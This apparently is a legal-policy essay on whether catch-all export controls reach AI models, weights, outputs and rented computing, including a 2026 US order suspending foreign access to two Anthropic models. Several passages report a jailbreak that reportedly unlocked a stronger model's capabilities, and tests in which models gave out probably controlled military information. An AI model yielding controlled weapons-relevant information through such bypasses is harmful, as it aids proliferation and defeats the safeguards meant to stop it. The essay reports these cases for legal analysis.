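A catch-all might have protected Ohkawara in one way, because the authorities would have needed evidence connecting the export to a weapons programme. But it can also leave an innocent company more exposed, because the case can depend on what a sales manager suspected about a customer two years earlier. No test can settle that, whereas the police could have tested whether the dryer was able to disinfect itself, and the district court criticised them for not doing so. Once officials know that a buyer was dangerous, an email that seemed trivial at the time can look like an obvious warning.

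This risk is greater where grounds for suspicion are enough to trigger the duty, since people can reasonably disagree about what is suspicious. A company that fears prosecution may turn away harmless customers. It has no reason to report those lost sales, so official statistics understate the cost of the rule as well as its benefits.

### Deterrence leaves few traces

Supporters of export controls argue that counting refusals misses the main benefit. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls wrote that licences deter the spread of weapons by making trade in the relevant materials more visible, and that they give governments the authority to stop a sale. It also cited the Group's growth from 15 countries to 38 as evidence of success. Growth shows that governments find the Group useful, but they might join for diplomatic reasons or to reassure trading partners.

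The argument about visibility is more convincing for listed items than for catch-alls, because officials receive no application for an ordinary sale of unlisted equipment. A catch-all instead has to deter buyers by making them expect awkward questions from the seller or a stop at the border.

The number of refusals a country reports does not show how well its catch-all controls work. Suppose that 100 buyers want unlisted equipment for a weapons programme. In one country, 80 never place an order because they expect questions, 15 give up when the seller asks about the end use, and officials refuse the remaining five. In another country, sellers ask nothing, officials happen to catch five buyers, and the other 95 get their equipment. Both countries report five refusals, but the first stopped all 100 buyers and the second stopped only five.

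Governments have better data when everyone must apply. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires students and researchers from many countries to obtain clearance before working on certain sensitive subjects. In 2025 officials approved 28,370 applications and refused 1,343, or about 4.5 per cent, according to UK government figures. They still don't know how many of the people they refused would have misused what they learned. Catch-all controls spare ordinary customers from applying, so officials can't calculate even the share of all customers they refuse.

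Three other kinds of evidence would reveal more than an annual total of licences. Auditors could place test orders containing obvious red flags and count how many sellers asked questions. Governments could check whether buyers they had refused later obtained the same equipment elsewhere. After a weapons programme ends, inspectors could trace its unlisted equipment back to the suppliers and find out what they had known. Each method has weaknesses. For example, a test order does not come from a real weapons buyer, and a programme that ended may not be typical of those that survived.

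In July 2026 the European Commission opened a public consultation on whether the EU's dual-use regulation has achieved its objectives and how to reduce the burden on businesses, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The consultation runs until 15 October.

So far, the evidence is better for the informed trigger than for the awareness trigger. Britain's stops show that officials with reason to worry about a shipment can use a catch-all to hold it, and the EU's low licence numbers suggest that this need not create much extra licensing work. Neither set of figures shows that sellers often recognise a weapons buyer without help from the government.

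## Is giving access to an AI model an export?

Under American law, a provider that lets a foreign customer query a hosted AI model is probably not exporting the model, because the catch-all rules for goods apply when an exporter transfers an item. British customs officers can stop a suspicious pump because it has to leave the country, but a hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and only questions and answers cross the border. Some of those answers may be exports. A separate American rule covers services and already forbids providers from knowingly helping with biological weapons, even if they export nothing.

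### Why a hosted model escapes the usual rule

In section 744.4 of the EAR, BIS restricts the export or transfer of "an item subject to the EAR". An item can be a physical good, software or technology, which in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. But a service is not an item. If a company lets a foreign laboratory run calculations on its computers, the laboratory may get exactly what it needs without the company sending it any goods, software or technology. Article 4 of the EU regulation has a similar limit, because it applies to exports of dual-use items.

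BIS has considered this problem in three advisory opinions for companies that sell cloud computing, meaning the use of distant computers over the internet. The first (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) went to a provider whose customers stored data or ran programs on its machines. The provider could not see which applications they ran. BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover the service because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending the customer non-public software, or a non-public manual on how to use the system, would be an export.

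The provider also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer retrieves them. BIS reasoned that an exporter must be in the United States and must have the authority of a party that receives the primary benefit of the transaction. The customer received that benefit but was abroad, and the provider was in the United States but did not receive it, so neither was the exporter. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

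By contrast, López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, expects the US government to hold an American customer responsible if it uploads controlled data to the cloud and someone in India then downloads it. She warns that no contract with the cloud provider could shift that responsibility.

The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the United States. The EAR treat such a release as an export to the person's country. A cloud provider employed foreign network administrators who might see its customers' controlled data. BIS decided that the provider was not making a deemed export because it was not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that BIS had overlooked the word "deemed": the rule treats anyone who shows controlled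 technology to a foreign national as an exporter, whether or not they would otherwise count as one. The objection seems right, and López-Casero reports that others in the field shared it.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to hosted AI. It dealt with customers who used an application on the seller's server without downloading it. A foreign user sent in data, and the server returned the processed result. BIS found no export of software, so even foreign government customers could use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a licence. But it wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", and did not explain when.

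The provider in the 2009 opinion supplied computing power for customers' own programs and data, whereas an AI company supplies a model that can produce information the customer never had. This difference matters because BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Such opinions also carry limited weight under the EAR because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nobody may rely on one as a determination that an item is subject to the rules.

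Companies have relied on the opinions anyway. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, noted that all three were still on the BIS website in 2026, even after a government letter to Anthropic treated access to two of its models as an export.

### When a customer downloads the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. Sending weights to a foreign customer is much like sending any other valuable file abroad. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are "the actual technology item itself".

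A catch-all control can apply to model weights that no control list mentions. BIS labels unlisted items EAR99, and section 744.4 covers them when the exporter has knowledge of a weapons use. If an American company emailed a custom protein-design model to a foreign institute, knowing that the institute wanted it for weapons work, the company would need a licence. The EU also counts sending software or technology electronically outside the Union as an export, so a European company could have a similar duty under Article 4.

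The result changes if the company publishes the weights for anyone to download. Section 744.4 applies only to items subject to the EAR, which exclude published information and software. A developer could therefore post a model openly and have no duty under that section, even if a weapons programme later downloaded it. Most leading biological tools were open source when Halstead surveyed them, so this exclusion removes much of the field from the item-based catch-all.

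A sale to an American citizen in Ohio is not an export either. If the customer is a foreign national, the deemed-export rule might apply, but it covers technology and source code and excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Weights do not fit neatly into any of these categories. They contain what the model has learned, which makes them more than an ordinary program, but they are not instructions that a programmer wrote.

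### When a customer queries a hosted model

With a hosted model, the customer does not receive the weights, so the government would have to argue that using the model releases it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Release* describes two ways to release technology or software: a foreign person inspects something that reveals technology or source code, or receives either one in a spoken or written exchange. An ordinary chatbot user sees neither the model's weights nor its source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating a chat as a release of the model "a considerable stretch" and cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

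The government could respond that a customer can copy a model's abilities by distillation, without seeing its weights. The customer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do with great effort. It argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code subject to the deemed-export rule, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

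The comparison works well for a foreign student in Boston. It is weaker for a customer abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export of software. But most customers are not distilling the model, and someone who wants help with one laboratory problem does not need a copy of it.

The better argument for applying export law concerns the model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued in late 2025 that an answer can itself be controlled technology. The legal definition depends on what the information is needed for, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. On this view, a provider could export technology many times a day even if the model never leaves its server.

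The article reports that the Law Reform Institute, a legal-policy organisation, tested models from four leading American developers with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on military exports. The testers asked plain questions about several categories of military items and did not try to get round the models' safeguards. Each model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check the answers, and the institute did not disclose the categories, so the tests do not establish how much controlled biological information the models would provide.

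Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, apply the argument to biology. They explain that the EAR control proprietary information about how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and that if a model sends such information to a foreign citizen, its developer or deployer could be responsible for an export. Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute, so their article does not independently confirm the argument in Just Security.

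According to Just Security, if a model's answer is an export, the exporter is the company that built and deployed the model, since the foreign user is only the recipient. This is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, in which the provider was not the exporter of a foreign customer's results, but those results came from the customer's own data and programs. An AI company has much more control over what the customer receives, because it decides how to train the model, which safeguards to add and who may use it.

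Just Security also warns that civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not prove fault. A company might be liable even if a user tricked the model into revealing controlled information. This warning mainly concerns listed technology, because the catch-all for unlisted items depends on the provider's knowledge or a notice from BIS.

### Foreign users at home and published answers

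Under the deemed-export rule, a customer's nationality can matter even when the customer is in the United States. Suppose a Canadian researcher in Manhattan asks a hosted model a question, and the answer contains technology that the EAR control. The provider may have made an export to Canada. But it may not need a licence, because exporters can send certain biological technologies to Australia Group countries without one, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. The same answer to a researcher from a country outside the Group might need a licence. If the researcher were an American citizen, the deemed-export rule would not apply.

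Most answers about biology will not raise this issue. A student who asks how enzymes work gets general information that may not meet the definition of technology. The EAR also exclude information that is published, is taught in catalogue courses, appears in published patents, or arises from fundamental research. Fundamental research is, roughly, scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions.

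Just Security gives three reasons why an AI answer might not count as published. A model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for public information. And an answer sent to one customer is not available to the public merely because anyone can use the model.

The first reason is convincing when a hosted tool proposes a new design, such as a protein that no publication describes. It is much less convincing when a chatbot paraphrases a textbook, since rewording public knowledge does not make it secret. Many useful answers fall between these cases. For example, a model might put steps from five published papers into a sensible order and correct a mistake in one of them. Someone would have to decide whether the result is new information or just a good summary, and Just Security notes that such a classification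 can take an expert hours.

The exclusion for fundamental research has a similar problem. A university team that uses a hosted model for work it plans to publish may be able to share its results freely. But the company's answer to the team did not necessarily arise from fundamental research, particularly if the company treats its methods as secret. BIS has not given authoritative guidance on AI outputs, according to Just Security.

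### When a customer receives a finished design

It is easier to classify the work as an export when a design firm delivers a file. Suppose a detergent maker in Denmark orders an enzyme design from an American firm. The firm's scientists run their models, choose a sequence and email it with instructions for production. The firm has deliberately sent specific information abroad, so it cannot easily claim that it merely rented out a computer. If the file contains technology, the firm is the exporter. It needs no licence for an ordinary unlisted enzyme, but would need one if it knew that the customer wanted the design for a biological weapon.

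The firm could argue that a sequence without instructions is not "technology", since the EAR do not cover information outside that definition. But a sequence may be the main thing a customer needs to make a protein, so the argument would be weaker for a custom design than for a sequence with no obvious use.

Design firms know more than most AI providers about what their customers want, because their staff discuss the specification and choose what to deliver. But if an order comes from an American company in Ohio, section 744.4 does not apply, because the firm exports nothing.

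### The American rule on services

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what people and companies do, whether or not an item moves. The section, published in the eCFR as *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids US persons to support biological weapons work anywhere in the world without a licence. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American engineer at an AI company in Singapore therefore has to obey the rule.

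"Support" includes performing any service "you know may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. The 2009 opinion quotes an older version, which applied only to services that would "directly assist" such work. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner traces the wider definition to a March 2021 amendment. A provider who helped a weapons laboratory fix its purification process might once have argued that the help was indirect, but that argument would now be difficult to make.

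The rule also has its own informed trigger, which lets BIS tell a US person that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support for weapons work. In principle, BIS could require an AI company to get a licence before serving a named foreign institute, without showing that any software or technology would leave the country. Officials could then use intelligence about a buyer much as they do when they stop a shipment of goods.

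Section 744.6 probably covers automated answers. In 2009 BIS applied it to cloud computing, even though the provider could not see what its customers were running. The service was outside the rest of the EAR, but BIS reasoned that section 744.6 could cover it, though only if the provider knew the service would help with weapons. Knowledge is harder to establish when answers are automated, because an employee may never read the exchange. The company would have more trouble claiming ignorance if its software flagged a conversation and an employee deliberately ignored the warning.

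It is less clear whether the rule covers American customers working in the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that American export controls do not or could not cover activities that occur entirely within the country and involve no foreign persons. Bloomfield and colleagues read section 744.6 as applying to biological weapons work in the United States and elsewhere. The section's wording supports their reading, because it refers to weapons work "in or by any country or destination worldwide", but CSET's view fits better with the general purpose of export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* does not settle the matter, because its phrase "wherever located" describes the US person rather than the weapons work.

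A provider who knowingly helped an American build a biological weapon could still face prosecution under ordinary criminal law. But a criminal ban does not create a licensing system, so a provider with doubts has no official way to ask whether to go ahead.

### Service rules in Europe, Britain and Australia

Article 8 of the EU regulation covers technical assistance, defined broadly enough to include advice, instruction and consulting by electronic means. According to Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*, the triggers in Article 8 resemble those for goods in Article 4. A provider needs authorisation if officials warn it about listed items connected with the assistance, and must notify its national authority if it is aware of a weapons use.

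This rule is narrower than the EU's catch-all for goods because it normally applies only to assistance with items on the EU's control list. Article 8(4) lets member states extend it to unlisted items. A hosted model that helped a foreign customer operate a listed fermenter could fall under the rule, but help with an unlisted fermenter could be covered only if a member state had extended the rule.

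Article 8 mostly does not cover customers inside the EU. It covers assistance from the EU to a non-EU country, assistance that EU providers give abroad, and assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU. The University of Liège's *List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance* includes cases involving visiting researchers. In one, a visitor to a European laboratory receives technical assistance with unlisted items. The university needs no authorisation in principle, unless the Article 8(4) catch-all applies. In another, a visiting researcher helps a laboratory back home with listed items by videoconference, which requires authorisation or notification. The videoconference is a useful comparison for AI because only information crosses the border, although a person still gives the advice.

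Britain restricts technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction through the Export Control Order 2008. Like the EU's rule, the order covers more than physical shipments, and whether it applies depends on what the provider knows or has been told by officials. It mainly covers weapons work abroad, so it is poorly suited to purely domestic requests. However, some of its controls on software and technology can apply to a transfer within Britain if the eventual weapons use will be overseas.

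Australia's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 1995 comes closest to a catch-all for services. It covers services as well as goods, with the same low threshold of reasonable suspicion. The Act treats supply and export as separate activities, so a provider appears to have the same duty towards a customer in Sydney as towards one abroad.

None of these three laws was written with AI models in mind. The most natural reading is that a company provides the assistance or service even when software writes the answer, because the company chose to offer it. A company could object that "technical assistance" implies an adviser who understands the customer's problem. That objection is stronger under the European and British rules than under Australia's, which refer simply to services.

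| Rule | Services covered | Automated answers | Customers at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: EAR section 744.6 | Any service that may assist biological weapons work, if the provider has knowledge | Probably covered, based on the 2009 opinion | Disputed for American customers |
| European Union: Article 8 | Technical assistance with listed items; unlisted items where a member state extends the rule | Probably covered, but the wording suits human advisers better | Mostly excluded, except temporary visitors from outside the EU |
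| United Kingdom: Export Control Order 2008 | Technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction | Probably covered, with similar uncertainty | Mainly concerned with weapons use abroad |
| Australia: Weapons of Mass Destruction Act 1995 | Any service that the provider reasonably suspects may assist a weapons programme | Probably covered | Appear to be covered |

### Is existing law enough?

Soon after the release of GPT-4, CSET argued that governments should look at their existing powers before creating new ones. It pointed out that American catch-all and US-person controls already forbid much of the conduct that worries people, and concluded that the government may in many cases already have the authority it needs. The US-person control applies even if the AI tool is foreign or open source. The current text of the regulations supports this reading, because the exception for published information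 applies only to a separate provision on advanced chips.

This argument is strong when a provider knows what its customer is doing. If an American design firm learns that a foreign customer is working on a weapon and keeps helping, the firm can't defend itself by saying that it only provided a service or that its software was free to download. CSET is also right that BIS can act on its own information by telling a company it needs a licence.

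CSET is less persuasive on free speech. It argues that the US-person control raises no First Amendment problem of prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it happens) because the control restricts activities, not information. That distinction works for a consultant who spends a year helping a weapons laboratory, but it is harder to maintain for a chatbot, whose entire service may be giving information.

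The larger weakness is that these rules impose no duty on a provider that has neither knowledge nor a warning from BIS. CSET acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that American law does not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology. A company that hosts a biological design tool could have thousands of customers and know very little about most of them.

Others argue that Congress needs to act before BIS can control remote access. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend BIS's authority to such use, and Mayer Brown's lawyers infer that legislators thought BIS lacked that authority. BIS itself had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but then issued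 a remote-access rule for chips although the bill had not become law.

The inference from the bill is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. The regulations and the three cloud opinions are better evidence, and they give BIS little basis for treating every foreign query as an export of the model. A general licence requirement for remote access would have a much stronger legal basis with new legislation.

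Section 744.6 already applies to an American provider that knows its service may help a biological weapons programme, whether or not anyone downloads a file. BIS took this position on cloud computing in 2009. The argument therefore goes too far if it means that BIS can do nothing about remote services today. The bill would matter more for a provider that doesn't know, because BIS could then require a licence for certain foreign customers or models without first showing a link to weapons. It would do little about an American citizen in Ohio who queries a model on a server in Virginia, because it is about access by foreigners.

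## What happened when the United States applied these powers to AI access?

Since May 2025, the US government has applied export controls to AI in three main ways. It warned suppliers of chips and computing about training AI models for weapons work, ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of its models, and restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips through data centres abroad. It designed none of these measures for biology. The order to Anthropic took effect within hours, but it cut off American customers too, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. Only the warning to suppliers depends on what the customer wants to make, as a catch-all for biological weapons would.

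### A warning about training models for weapons

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and new controls on certain AI model weights. In May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older catch-all controls remained, and on 13 May BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on how they might apply to AI training.

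BIS had determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The statement explained that existing catch-alls, including the one for biological weapons in section 744.4, may require a licence when a company knows that an AI model will serve one of these uses. It did not create a new control.

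The warning covers three kinds of activity. A chip supplier may need a licence to ship to a data-centre company if it knows the company will train such a model for a customer from one of these countries. A data-centre company that already has the chips may need a licence before it lets someone use them for that training, because BIS treats a change of end use or end user as a transfer. And a US person may need a licence to support the training in any way, even without supplying a chip.

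Suppose a data centre in Malaysia uses American chips, and an institute in China asks it to train a model on virus sequences. The data centre's manager knows that the institute works on biological weapons. The company might need a licence to use its chips for the job, and an American engineer on its staff might need one to help. If the manager has good reason to think that the model is for vaccine research, the warning does not apply. But she can't protect the company by avoiding questions, because BIS reminded companies that they may not "self-blind".

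BIS could have been clearer about what a supplier has to know. The introduction to its list of activities refers to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, but the entries mention only knowledge that the training is for a party from one of the listed countries. The introduction applies to the whole list, so the narrower reading, under which the supplier must also know of such a use, is probably right. A cautious company might still turn down every Chinese customer rather than argue the point with BIS.

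The statement also leaves a large gap for AI services, because it covers training but not a laboratory sending questions to a finished model.

The Entity List may be the most serious threat to foreign companies. BIS warned that it could list a foreign company for training models that could support weapons or military-intelligence uses, even if the company had not violated the EAR. A listed data centre could then have trouble buying American chips. That gives BIS some influence over companies it would struggle to prosecute.

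It is hard to tell how many jobs the warning stopped, since suppliers had no reason to announce the ones they turned down. The warning did not end the general practice of renting chips to Chinese companies. The control depended on knowledge of a weapons use, and most of these customers presumably gave no sign of working on weapons.

### The letter that shut down two models

In June 2026 the government used the informed trigger on the AI developer Anthropic for two models, Mythos 5, its most advanced at the time, and Fable 5, a version with extra guardrails for public use. Mythos had alarmed security experts because it could exploit software weaknesses unusually quickly, and Anthropic had at first released it only to selected partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

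The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, while its other models stayed available.

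Although the order did not bar Americans from using the models, they lost access because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users in time. An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Business customers are harder to check because one corporate account may serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

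The letter relied on military-intelligence and emerging-technology grounds, not on the catch-all for biological weapons. The military-intelligence ground concerns items that might help foreign military intelligence agencies, and BIS had also relied on it in its May 2025 statement. In American export law, emerging technology means new technology that officials consider essential to national security but that may not yet be on a control list.

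Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Gold reported that Amazon had found what the government considered a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's guardrails. According to Gold, the technique gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

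If Anthropic was right about other models, the order did little to keep the jailbreak's results from foreign users, who could have used a competitor's model. The government might reply that Mythos was much more capable than competitors' models, so the same jailbreak posed a greater risk. Neither side published enough information to settle this.

The letter was also an unusual use of the informed trigger. When officials warn a pump manufacturer about a suspicious buyer, other customers can still buy pumps. The letter to Anthropic named two products and covered every foreigner, including those the government had no reason to suspect. A worry about Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not by itself justify cutting off a Canadian accountant. Officials may have thought that anyone abroad could pass on the model's answers, but that argument would justify closing almost any useful service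 to foreigners.

The episode did show that the power can work extremely quickly. Anthropic could shut down its models from its own offices, whereas customs officers have to find a shipment before it leaves the port. The government could not have cut off access this way if people already had copies of the weights.

### How access returned

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of "trusted" US organisations. The order was about foreigners, but it also affected US organisations because they employ foreign nationals and because Anthropic had closed the model to everyone. Gold reported that Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand on risks that neither disclosed.

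Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the export controls on both models, and said it would begin restoring access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" is an odd word for an export control, because a licensing officer normally decides whether a particular item may go to a particular user, and Lutnick's description sounds more like a safety review of a product.

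Lutnick also confirmed in a letter that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence. Reuters saw the letter, and Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes Anthropic's commitments from it. The company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models, and to report any malicious activity to the government.

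The last commitment resembles the awareness trigger in the Australia Group guidelines. But "malicious activity" is much broader than weapons work, and could cover attempts to commit bank fraud as well as to make a toxin. The commitment also bound only Anthropic, so a malicious customer could take the same request to a company that had not made the same commitment.

The informed trigger therefore gave the government a good bargaining position. The government stopped a company from selling its best products, then obtained promises about products that did not yet exist. This may have improved security, but Congress had set no standard for deciding which promises were enough. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had a stake in this because the White House had asked it to limit its forthcoming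 GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners.

The plaintiff in the Legion lawsuit over the directive dropped the case before any ruling, so no court decided whether letting a foreigner query a hosted model is an export, or whether the government's two grounds could justify an order covering every foreign national. Because the government withdrew the order so soon, a similar letter would raise both questions again.

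### Why renting chips became a problem

The third measure concerns computing power. American rules prevented companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips without a licence, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers.

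BIS had already used a licence condition to address part of this problem. A BIS rule on chip exports to China, published in January 2026, required recipients to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). This protected against misuse of chips sold under those licences, but did not cover third-country data centres whose chips had not needed one.

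BIS (2026) announced a broader rule on 15 November 2026 that added section 744.24 to the EAR and took effect four days later. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers see this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

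A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides too much computing to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. The same requirement covers resale from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. "Knowledge" has its usual meaning under the EAR. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its chips will end up serving such customers.

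The limit is 12 million in aggregate "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also counts computing across "linked data centers" that share resources as a single system, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading work among several buildings.

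Suppose a data centre in Singapore has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 to a Chinese retailer and 400 to a German carmaker whose ultimate parent is in Beijing. As WilmerHale describes the calculation, both customers count, so their combined 900 chips exceed the limit. The operator needs a licence even though neither customer would exceed the limit alone, nobody suspects either customer of military work, and the carmaker's staff are all in Stuttgart.

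The retailer might qualify for an exception if it used the chips only to recommend products to shoppers and the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes systems that generate new content, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out. A chatbot that helped shoppers choose a coat would probably not qualify.

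The rule can also affect access to AI models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries. If a French AI company rented 2,000 chips in Singapore to run a chatbot mainly for Chinese businesses, the data centre might need a licence even though its direct customer was French. However, the rule covers a model only when it runs on enough of the relevant chips.

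The licence requirement also appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because it applies to hardware that goes to a foreign country or is put to a different use there. Chips that stay in Virginia have not been exported, even if a customer in Shanghai uses them.

### Making data centres check their customers

Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter that sees no red flag can usually accept what a customer tells it, but Section 744.24 requires more. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the restricted countries, and that BIS expects the data centres to check.

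To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the supplier should obtain and keep records of the checks the data centre runs on its customers, which means learning about companies the supplier does not sell to. The checks should cover direct and indirect ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The supplier must also warn the data centre that it will need permission if it later starts providing restricted access.

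Lawyers differ somewhat on what follows when a data centre cannot or will not give its supplier enough information. National Law Review and Jones Day treat this as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. WilmerHale and Katten say it creates a presumption that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The difference may be small in practice, because either reading gives the supplier a strong reason not to ship. A presumption would matter more in an enforcement case, where the supplier would have to explain why it had not known.

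This gives suppliers less reason to avoid asking questions, because a buyer's silence now counts against the sale. But the rule can also hurt buyers who have innocent reasons for withholding information. A data centre's contracts may forbid it to name its customers, or local privacy law may prevent it from handing over their records.

A data centre operator can at least answer these questions in most cases. It can look up where a company has its headquarters, trace who owns it, and measure how much computing each customer uses, although a buyer may hide behind a shell company. The supplier does not have to find out why a Chinese retailer wants 500 chips.

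### Did BIS need permission from Congress?

The main legal objection to section 744.24 is that BIS may have extended its own authority. WilmerHale argues that if the new rule requires a licence for providing computing itself, it creates a significant exception to the agency's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The firm also considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

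BIS can reply that it is still controlling chips, which are plainly items subject to the EAR. Requiring a licence for a new shipment fits this theory well, because the exporter is sending hardware abroad and the licence requirement depends on how someone will use it, as it has under catch-all controls for decades. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS called the control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

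The theory is less convincing for chips that are already abroad. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country, even if the same company keeps the chips in the same racks. It therefore requires a licence when a data centre signs a new contract with a Chinese customer. The May 2025 statement had already applied this idea to weapons-related training, but section 744.24 extends it to ordinary commercial computing.

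BIS's position is weakest on contracts that predate the rule. Data centres that already provided significant computing to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, even though the use of their chips has not changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated consequence of not getting one is that the data centre could "face future export restrictions", which threatens its supply of chips rather than fining it for breaking a rule.

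BIS has also claimed that some of these arrangements were already illegal. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* argues that this wording did not expressly cover a Chinese company that merely rented the chips, and mocks BIS for maintaining that it always had. WilmerHale reads BIS's claim more narrowly, as being that an older requirement applies when the restricted company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS has urged companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

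In June 2026, BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but it confirmed that older rules still required a licence for advanced chips destined for companies headquartered in China, anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The dispute is about whether renting chips counts as receiving them. Law firms that advise chip and data-centre companies have an interest in a narrow reading, but their complaint about notice is reasonable, because a company can't easily follow a rule that the government explains three years later.

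Congress could remove much of this uncertainty by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote access to AI chips. The bill was not law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026, and if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. BIS is accepting comments on its own rule until 19 January, so the details of section 744.24 may also change.

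### Why the lessons for biology are limited

The table compares how each measure would affect a foreign weapons laboratory that wanted to query a hosted biological model.

| Measure | Trigger | What it restricts | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS statement, May 2025 | Knowledge that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Advanced chips and US persons' help for AI training | None on its use of a finished model |
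| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Notice from the government | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Blocked those two models for 18 days |
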